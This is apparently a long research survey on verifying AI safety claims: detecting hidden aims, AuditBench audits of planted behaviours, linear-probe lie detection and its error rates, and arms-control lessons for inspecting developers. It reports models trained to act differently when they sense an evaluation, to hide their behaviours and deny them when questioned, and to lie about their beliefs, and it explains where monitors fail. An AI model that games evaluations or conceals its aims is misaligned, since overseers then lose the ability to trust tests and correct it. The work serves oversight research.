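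The proof is short because the assumption that two such models exist already contains most of the conclusion. To show that the assumption is realistic, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open-weight model to give one response when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in real use. On new questions, it gave the intended response every time. Ordinary training can therefore produce such a model, but Santos-Grueiro trained this one to behave that way deliberately.

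The argument rules out certainty, but a clean test record can still be evidence. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the tests would expose half of the models that have one. A clean record then lowers the chance to about 5 percent. Longer tests would lower it further, but if one in five models with a hidden aim would never reveal it, no amount of testing could bring the chance below about 2 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, so developers and their critics can disagree about how much evidence the same clean record provides.

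### How perfect the concealment has to be

A model with a hidden aim produces exactly the same test record as a model without one only if it conceals the aim perfectly. If it revealed the aim once in every 1,000 tests on average, 3,000 independent tests would have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. If it revealed the aim once in a million tests, the chance would be 0.3 percent. Behavioural tests are therefore good at exposing clumsy concealment, and a long clean record is evidence against it.

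Testers also have to recognise when an act reveals a hidden aim. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a single dangerous act can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again. Models make plenty of ordinary mistakes, and a tester who treated each one as a sign of a hidden aim would conclude that every model had a hidden aim.

### Whether a test can pass for ordinary use

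A model that behaves well only in tests needs some way to recognise them. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far its behaviour can differ between tests and real use:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and its probability in real use. *I* is the amount of information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the cues available to the model carry about whether it is being tested or in real use. If the cues carry no information, the model has to behave the same way in both. If they carry 0.005 nats, the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

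A ten-point difference is large if the action is catastrophic. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in a thousand, testers would have to reduce the information to half a millionth of a nat. Current tests are far from that level, since models can often recognise them. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever had written various instructions. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer for instructions from MASK, an honesty test, but seldom for instructions from real users.

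Testers can get closer to ordinary use by replaying real conversations, but few real conversations give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. To find out what a model would do with control of a bank's payments, a tester has to stage the situation, and the model may detect that it is staged. A model might also act on a hidden aim only after something that testers can't fake convincingly, such as news of an event that has not happened yet.

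Testers can also vary the cues. In a simulation of the lava field, Santos-Grueiro compared a reliable agent with one that took a risky shortcut whenever guardrails were scarce. Across 100,000 test runs with guardrails everywhere, each failed about 0.01 percent of the time. When half of the layouts had no guardrails, the reliable agent still hardly ever failed, while the other failed 48 percent of the time. Removing the guardrails from a few tests would have exposed the problem at once, but testers would first have had to guess that guardrails were the cue.

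An imperfect imitation of real use may not bring out a model's hidden behaviour. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions given to the small trained model, only one of 1,440 prompts that implied real use produced the response it had learned for real use. Most of the others produced neither of its learned responses. This was a crude switch in a small model, and a more capable model might recognise real use in any wording. Testers could then bring out the hidden behaviour more easily with a realistic imitation, but it would be harder to make one that the model classified as real use.

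### What governance documents ask for

This problem matters in practice if laws require developers to show that their models have no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks to see whether outsiders could check what each one asks for. They define the audit gap as the difference between the access needed for the evidence a rule requires and the access outside verifiers have. They rank access in five levels: behaviour only, documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and access by state authority.

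The paper gives each document a colour. Green means that outsiders can routinely verify the claims, amber that they could with special access arrangements, and red that they would need access that no outside verifier has at scale. The table has 16 amber entries, three red, one part green and part amber, and a UN resolution without a colour. The text counts four red entries, apparently because it includes SB-1047, a Californian bill, twice. The governor vetoed that bill, so only two red entries became law: the parts of the EU's AI Act on human oversight and conformity checks, and SB-53, California's law on transparency about advanced AI.

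The coding is open to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and relied on summaries for the rest. They also coded SB-53 red, although they list it as needing only behavioural tests and documents, which outsiders can often get. They did so because such evidence cannot support what they take a report under SB-53 to imply, including that the model has no hidden objectives. Someone who reads SB-53 as a duty to follow and document a process would see a smaller gap, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that regulators may have intended this reading.

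The paper's other main concept is fragile assurance, which does not depend on the colours. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if what testers observed does not support what the developer claims. The claim "The model passed 10,000 tests, so it has no hidden aims" is fragile even if anyone can repeat the tests, although the model may in fact have no hidden aims.

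Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough for many lesser claims, such as whether a system treats two groups of people differently or handles specified kinds of bad input. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, received the only partly green entry because it mostly deals with claims like these. For hidden aims, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model as well as behavioural tests.

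### Four teams look for a planted aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to find a hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, which is software that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the aim then tried to discover it.

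*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) also notes.

It is harder to say which part of the access mattered. Seth and Sankarapu emphasise tools for interpreting the model's internal activity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that success depended heavily on samples of the training data. The losing team had neither weights nor data, so its failure fits both explanations. If success depended on the data, access to weights alone would help a verifier much less than the result suggests. The experiment shows that skilled people can find a hidden aim under good conditions, but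 with one model and four teams, it does not show how often they would.

### What 56 planted behaviours add

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the search many times. They built 56 models from an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another flattered Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally.

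Many of the models initially confessed to their hidden behaviours when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and trained the models not to confess in response. Confessions became much rarer, but the hidden behaviours remained. A developer who trains away every worrying answer could accidentally get the same result.

The investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With an ordinary chat window, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model that flattered Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the flattery's target.

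Neither of these tools requires access to the model's weights. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall. One, which pushed models towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent. Models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. The investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On that group, no tool improved on the chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model with a hidden aim would resemble.

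A better investigator would probably find more, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. But a higher score would not establish that a model has no hidden aims. All 56 models had something hidden, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden aim in a model that has none. An investigator that gets ten guesses can also succeed without identifying which guess is right.

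### Probes and the signs of deception

A verifier can look for signs of deception while the model is writing, without having to guess its aim. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. Researchers fit the coefficients to examples they have labelled honest or deceptive. They can set the threshold so that, say, 1 percent of honest responses trigger a false alarm.

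Probes performed impressively in early tests. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes scored above 0.99 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, on models with planted triggers for bad behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested probes on more realistic deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to Seth and Sankarapu, those probes scored AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

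Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in the published code that sets the detection threshold. With the error fixed, detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at strict thresholds. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to find false reports in their errands, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, it caught only 7 of the 37 false reports (18.9 percent). This probe would pass the minimum AUROC of 0.95 that Seth and Sankarapu propose for probes in audits. The 1 percent rate applied to each turn, and errands averaged 16 turns, so the false-alarm rate for a whole errand was probably higher. The probe also examined transcripts of Gemini's work replayed through a different, smaller model, so it could not have detected an aim that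 existed only inside Gemini.

Probes face a harder test with models that learned to lie in training than with models that were just told to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep a secret. One secretly assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when a user asked it to translate a sentence about themselves into French. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender, but its written reasoning showed that it was lying.

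Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Methods that did not read the written reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models that revealed their secrets in their reasoning, which a more careful model might not do. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other tools, but cannot yet support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

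Hidden aims are hard to detect partly because there may be no single signal of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight improved it by 0.108, but a verifier looking for an unknown aim can't do that. More access to the model does not necessarily solve this. In tests of lie detection on four open-weight models, Goyal and colleagues found that the first layer of internal activity they opened to the detector was crucial, but further layers did not always help with unfamiliar types of lie.

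### What an alarm is worth

Even a good probe gives mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a model produces 100,000 responses and 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. A probe that catches 95 percent of the 100 deceptive responses will raise 95 correct alarms. If it also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 honest responses, it will raise 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are correct.

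The table shows how this share changes with the rate of deception for two probes, one that detects 95 percent of deceptive responses and one that detects 73.2 percent, the corrected figure. Both give false alarms on 1 percent of honest responses.

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Correct alarms at 95% detection | Correct alarms at 73.2% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 43% |
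| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The rate of deception matters far more here than the quality of detection. A probe may work well in a stress test where a model deceives a quarter of the time, but produce almost only false alarms in ordinary use, where deception is much rarer. Reducing the false alarm rate helps most. If the probe flagged only 1 in 10,000 honest responses and still caught 95 percent of deceptive ones, about 90 percent of its alarms would be correct at a deception rate of 1 in 1,000.

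A probe whose alarms are usually false can still save work. Reviewers would have to read 1,094 responses instead of 100,000, and those would include 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. This is useful if reviewers can recognise deception when they read it, as they could with the faked return label, but less useful if the probe's alarm is the only evidence.

A verifier might instead judge the whole model by its number of alarms, but this works only if the verifier knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. At a rate of 1 percent, an honest model would trigger about 1,000 alarms in 100,000 responses, typically varying by about 30 through chance, so 1,094 would look suspicious. But if the rate were 1.1 percent for this model's users, an honest model would trigger about 1,100.

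### Why planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from models in which researchers planted the deception. Cooney and colleagues note that nobody has examples of a highly capable model that is misaligned and hides it, which is the case that worries people most. Results on planted aims may make the methods look better than they are.

Planting an aim usually means training a model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models before and after that training. Even on unrelated text, the differences showed what the training had been about, and an AI investigator could use them to identify the training's purpose. The paper calls these signals "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training,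 which mixes many kinds of data and goals. An aim that emerged gradually during realistic training might leave weaker and more scattered traces, and there might be no earlier copy of the model without the aim for comparison.

Auditors in these experiments also know that there is something to find, and the experimenters can confirm a correct finding. An auditor of a real model has neither advantage and must decide when to stop looking.

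Planted aims can also make detectors look worse than they are. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. In either case the model is not lying, so a lie detector is right not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of trained models that researchers use in such tests and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

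Researchers tried to avoid this by choosing models whose written reasoning revealed what the models believed, but this approach is circular. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect. The tests therefore leave out the lies that nobody can detect, which matter most to a verifier who wants to rule out a hidden aim.

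### Why nobody can yet prove that a model is honest

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact specification in every case, which would avoid the problems of sampling and false alarms. The checks on the Riemann proof were so convincing partly because experts had already agreed on a formal statement of the hypothesis, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means for a model to be honest.

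A natural definition of an honest model is one that never asserts what it believes to be false, but this requires defining what a model believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. This definition is practical but does not always give one answer. For example, someone who says they left their keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which. Researchers can work out an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming familiar goals such as food and safety, but they are unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs.

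A model's apparent beliefs also shift with its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and it maintained this claim under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. It is unclear whether a Gemini model that says "I am Qwen" is lying, acting or mistaken, and a formal specification would have to settle every such case.

Even with a specification, the proof would have to cover every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text units, a message of only ten units could take about 10<sup>47</sup> forms. To avoid checking each one, the proof would have to rely on some general fact about how the weights produce honest answers, and researchers don't know of one.

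Proofs are more realistic for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers could try to prove, for example, that a system cannot make a payment without a person's approval. Such a guarantee would limit the harm a dishonest model could do through payments, even if no one had discovered its aims. The model might still persuade the person to approve a harmful payment.

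## What AI developers keep secret, and why checking exposes it

A verifier who can only question a model learns little about its aims. Examining the weights, training data and records reveals more, but it also exposes information the developer has reason to protect. This is a problem even when the developer's claim is true, because the evidence is often in the same files and buildings as the secrets. For example, to show that it trained a model within a limit on computing power, a developer might have to produce logs that also reveal how it trained the model.

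### What disclosure would cost

Secrets differ in who would suffer from their disclosure and in whether anyone could repair the damage.

| Secret | A check that could expose it | Main cost of disclosure | Can the owner recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | White-box testing | Others can run and alter the model | No |
| Training methods | Review of training code or logs | Rivals catch up | No, but methods go out of date |
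| Training data | Search for forbidden material | Rivals copy the selection; lawsuits; loss of privacy | Rarely |
| User records | Repeating logged work to confirm the logs | Harm to users | No |
| Unreleased models | Full inventory of what the chips did | Rivals learn the company's plans | The cost mostly ends at release |
| Security details | Site inspection | Theft and sabotage become easier | Often, by changing the defences |
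| National-security uses | Full inventory of what the chips did | Adversaries learn about military or intelligence work | Seldom |
| Embarrassing facts | Interviews and internal reports | Lost customers, fines or lawsuits | With time |

Developers usually fear theft of the weights most. A thief can run the model without paying to train it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Baker and colleagues accordingly define confidentiality as the protection of models, data and code, especially from theft. Training methods are harder to steal than weights, but they are easier to remember. An inspector who spends an afternoon reading training code may well remember that the company has dropped an expensive technique its rivals still use, even though nobody could memorise billions of weights.

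Sometimes the valuable secret is only that something works. Inventors face a version of this problem, which economists call Arrow's disclosure paradox. A buyer cannot judge an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper on how inventors can safely reveal ideas to buyers, adds that merely knowing a feat is achievable can be highly valuable. If a developer proves to a regulator that it trained a leading model with a tenth of the usual computing power, any rival who hears of the result learns that such a method exists and is worth looking for, even if the proof hides the method completely.

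User records are a special case, because the people they describe never agreed to an inspection. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) lists some recent leaks. Hundreds of thousands of conversations that people had shared from the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable, and data brokers reportedly sold chatbot transcripts that included patient information typed in by healthcare workers. A verifier who repeats a sample of a data centre's work would handle the same kind of material, although verification did not cause these leaks. In some cases, the private information is the evidence needed for the check. For example, an employer might want to confirm that an AI system correctly judged an employee fit for work, when that judgement rests on the employee's medical records.

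A check can also expose information unrelated to the claim. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors who come only to count chips may see the security systems protecting those chips. A full inventory of a company's computing work would show whether it had carried out a forbidden training run, but would also reveal any work it does for an army or intelligence service.

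Embarrassing facts are the hardest to classify. A developer may want to hide that it skipped a planned test or that its staff objected to a release. Disclosing such facts could hurt the company, but it would not help anyone steal a model or build a weapon. Outsiders often need these facts most, and a developer can easily describe them as trade secrets.

Governments impose secrecy too. A company with classified contracts cannot show that work to an inspector who lacks clearance. Export controls can have a similar effect, because showing technical details to a foreigner may count as exporting them. China proposed new export controls on AI technologies in October 2026. Under such rules, a developer may need its own government's permission before it can prove something to a foreign verifier.

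### The verifier's own secrets

A test is most useful while the developer does not know the questions. A developer that knows them could train the model to answer them correctly, or to fail only those questions to make it look harmless. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can read the questions in its logs once testers ask them.

Tests of dangerous abilities are even more sensitive, because the questions themselves can reveal secrets. If a government laboratory knows that amateurs who try to produce a certain pathogen nearly always fail at the same step, it will want to test whether a model can help with that step. Anyone who read the questions could then learn where the difficulty lies. Governments also hide how they detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mention research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this dilemma: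 a state that reveals its evidence of another's cheating may find it harder to detect cheating in future.

Mistakes in a test are harder to find when the test is secret. Engineers discovered the faulty graders in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the grading code. A developer who hears only that its model failed a secret test cannot find out whether the grader was wrong, and has to trust the verifier. If the developer won't hand over the model and the verifier won't hand over the test, they need a way to run the test on the model without either side being able to spy on the other.

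### The two limits on inspection

Governments have had the same trouble with weapons for at least a century. Two states could save money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspections thorough enough to remove the fear of cheating would reveal too much. A visit to confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also show how best to attack the base.

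Their mathematical model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. For a deal to deter cheating, the potential cheat must stand to lose at least as much as it expects to gain:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the probability that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the probability that the monitoring state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value the two states save by having a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is the advantage of having the new weapon over being caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the effort, and *δ* is the discount factor for future periods, slightly below 1.

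Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *δ* is 0.99. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the monitoring state needs to notice it about a third of the time, but if the chance is 20 percent, that rises to 87 percent of the time. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring.

The deal also has to be safe for the state that opens itself up. The more the other side learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If *τ*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating and *τ*<sub>max</sub> is the highest that is still safe, a deal with inspections is possible only if

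*τ*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *τ*<sub>max</sub>

If the safe maximum in the example were 60 percent, the states could agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. States need no inspections if spies and satellites already provide enough monitoring.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon and however strong the temptation to cheat. A more powerful weapon requires more monitoring, but in this model power alone does not prevent a deal, contrary to the common claim that AI is too powerful for rivals to limit by agreement.

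### What the historical cases show

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reliably notice one. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

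Iraq is the most troubling of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

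A verifier can mistake an AI developer's refusal to share records for strong evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose one developer in ten has broken a rule, all the rule-breakers refuse to show their training logs, and nine in ten of the others also refuse, to protect their methods. A refusal then raises the probability that a developer has broken the rule from 10 percent to only about 11 percent. Refusals become informative only if honest developers can show their logs without exposing their methods.

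American and Soviet negotiators found such a way for the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. Its later proposal allowed access to only one production facility. A sensor there would reveal whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, but not the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also reexamined their military's objections to inspections and concluded that these had more to do with hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

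Coe and Vaynman show that negotiators in all these cases worried about what inspections would reveal, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international status quo while its rivals want to upset it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, hostile aims do not matter if monitoring is good enough, because neither side would gain by cheating. The Iraqi case partly supports both views, since inspections were so dangerous to Saddam because the United States wanted to remove his regime. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly holds that we need to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before working out how to enforce an agreement.

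### Where AI falls between missiles and biotechnology

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy.

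Each scale affects one of the two limits on inspection. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating, which raises the minimum level of monitoring. Widespread use of a technology lowers the safe maximum, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

Long-range missiles in fixed silos are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few other uses. Biotechnology is difficult in both respects. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. Nuclear technology is difficult only in the first respect. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need close access, but the plant has little to do with the rest of a country's army or industry, which helps explain why so many states tolerate nuclear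 inspectors.

Like biotechnology, AI has both civilian and military uses. The same model can plan deliveries or military supplies, and models are spreading through both armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect agreements that limit military AI to fail, and suggest that governments try to regulate how states use such technologies rather than whether they possess them.

Large data centres are more promising for verification than AI models. They are comparatively easy to find because they are big buildings full of specialised chips and need a great deal of electricity and cooling. But one data centre may serve commercial customers, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency. Daley notes that a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they were to confirm that a training run stayed under a limit. The answers could also show how quickly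 the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Data centres are easier to distinguish than AI models but nearly as integrated with other activities, so an agreement about them would depend mainly on protecting the other secrets inside.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Each inspection would provide some assurance but also an opportunity to spy.

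An invented example shows what the difference between three and seven inspections might have meant. Suppose that 20 tremors a year look suspicious, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would find the test 15 percent of the time, and seven would find it 35 percent. If five of the 20 tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 60 percent with three inspections and 92 percent with seven. So three inspections might be enough to deter a long series of tests, but even seven would probably miss a single test.

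Calculations like this cannot determine which risk a government should accept, and Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

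Daley thinks better technology would only partly protect secrets during verification. It might let a verifier confirm more while seeing less, but a tool that finds violations in a stream of data can also find secrets in it. A series of reports covering only how much computing power a laboratory used could reveal how often it runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could learn more by combining these records with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. The inspected state's rival may also store the data and analyse it years later with far better AI.

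Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A state that fears what the other side could infer from its data shares less of it, which leaves the other side less certain that the state is complying. What counts as adequate verification is also a political question, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better AI helps the monitor detect violations but also makes it harder to know what else the monitor can infer.

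No such agreement exists, so this is an argument about how a future one might go wrong. The loop is not inevitable. In the INF talks, a narrower form of inspection reduced the fear of spying and made agreement easier. Some of the information Daley worries about would be available without inspections, from job advertisements and satellite images, so the strength of the argument depends on how much inspections would add.

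As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. A monitoring arrangement is filterable if it can separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and if the inspected party can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen does not qualify. The missile sensor came close to meeting the requirement for one narrow question. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether monitoring of large data centres can be filterable when the other side is a hostile state.

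Another approach is to give access to a neutral third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that in principle this would remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, both sides have to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side has not infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

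### Measuring what leaks

Leakage is what a verifier learns beyond whether the claim is true. Researchers can measure it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a verifier knows only that a data centre's chip count is one of 1,024 equally likely numbers. An inspection that reveals the exact count leaks 10 bits. If the inspectors report only which of eight equal ranges the count falls into, they leak 3 bits.

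*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system that limits how much a verifier can learn about private files, such as a company's software. An AI auditor examines the files and answers the verifier's questions without showing the files. It runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. A verifier with unlimited questions could gradually reconstruct the software, so the system restricts questions, and the paper proves that a verifier can extract at most about 80 bits per session. One version sends some of the private information to an outside AI company, which the owner of the files must then also trust.

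A limit of 80 bits per session protects a large model's weights very well but might not protect a password that someone left in the code. A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain 16 trillion bits, so extracting them all would take 200 billion sessions. A ten-character password, usually stored at eight bits per character, is only 80 bits and could fit in one session.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, makes the general objection that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm. The paper considers programs that process confidential data and might cooperate with someone outside to leak it, using a tiny channel for the few facts that matter most. A saboteur could learn from a single bit whether a data centre's backup power is working tonight. Counting bits is therefore most useful for large secrets, such as model weights, whose value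 depends on having all or most of the data. For a small but critical secret, the inspected party has to consider what each possible answer would reveal.

Small leaks also add up. A weekly session that leaks up to 80 bits would leak up to 4,160 bits in a year, enough for about 520 characters of text. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a related case, in which AI systems question one another to help a judge reach a correct decision. Transcripts can gradually reveal a good deal of hidden information even when the answers are accurate, and so can a decision to break off the exchange. Shorter exchanges and less precise answers might reduce the leakage, but either could also make the judge's decision less reliable.

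Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured how much information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. This is evidence that inspectors could test a monitoring method for leaks before using it, much as they would test how well it detects violations. Daley cautions that six narrow tasks do not show that a whole monitoring system could filter out secrets well enough to protect them from a state, which could ask repeated questions over many years and combine the answers with its own intelligence.

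### How much has to stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights and for detailed knowledge of how to misuse a model, because disclosing either is irreversible and could help people cause serious harm. Secrecy about training methods mostly serves a commercial interest in keeping a company ahead of its rivals, though governments may share that interest if the rivals are in a hostile country.

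Critics reply that developers withhold much that would help neither thieves nor rivals. A team led by the University of Cambridge examined 30 leading AI agents and found that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four, according to the university's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The developers shared plenty about what their agents could do. If they were silent mainly for fear of rivals, they would probably be at least as guarded about abilities as about safety. Developers may also never have written some of the missing documents, rather than keeping them secret.

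A safety report that included the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse the model, and a developer could object to detailed reports for that reason. But the developer could leave out the prompts and still publish what it tested, how often the safeguards failed and what it changed afterwards.

Nuclear history also suggests that states can reveal more than they first think. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases and let each other's inspectors stand close to sensitive missiles and warheads. This is a good precedent for disclosing the locations of data centres, which are hard to hide anyway, but a poor one for giving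 inspectors access to model weights, because they could copy the weights and have a working model, which they can't do with a warhead by looking at it.

States can also disclose information without waiting for a treaty. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes that they prove their compliance through voluntary openness and publicly available data. An AI developer could do the same. The weakness is that whoever volunteers information also chooses what to reveal. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will already have revealed anything it would benefit from disclosing, so disclosing whatever it still hides would probably hurt it. For a company, the hidden information could be a dangerous technical detail or just evidence of careless work.

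Better checks on training data could reduce how much developers need to publish about it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that verification techniques would let weaker disclosure rules provide meaningful guarantees. For instance, a developer might publish only a summary of its data while a verifier confirmed in private that the summary was accurate. One difficulty is deciding when a text counts as being in the data. If a rule counts only matching strings of words, a developer can get around it by rewording the text.

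Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Contracts can limit what evaluators disclose, and zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm a claim without revealing anything else. If such tools work, developers will have less reason to refuse checks to protect their weights or training methods. A developer whose claim is false will still have a reason to refuse, because even a perfectly private check would reveal that the claim is false.

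## Outside evaluators who see secrets under confidentiality terms

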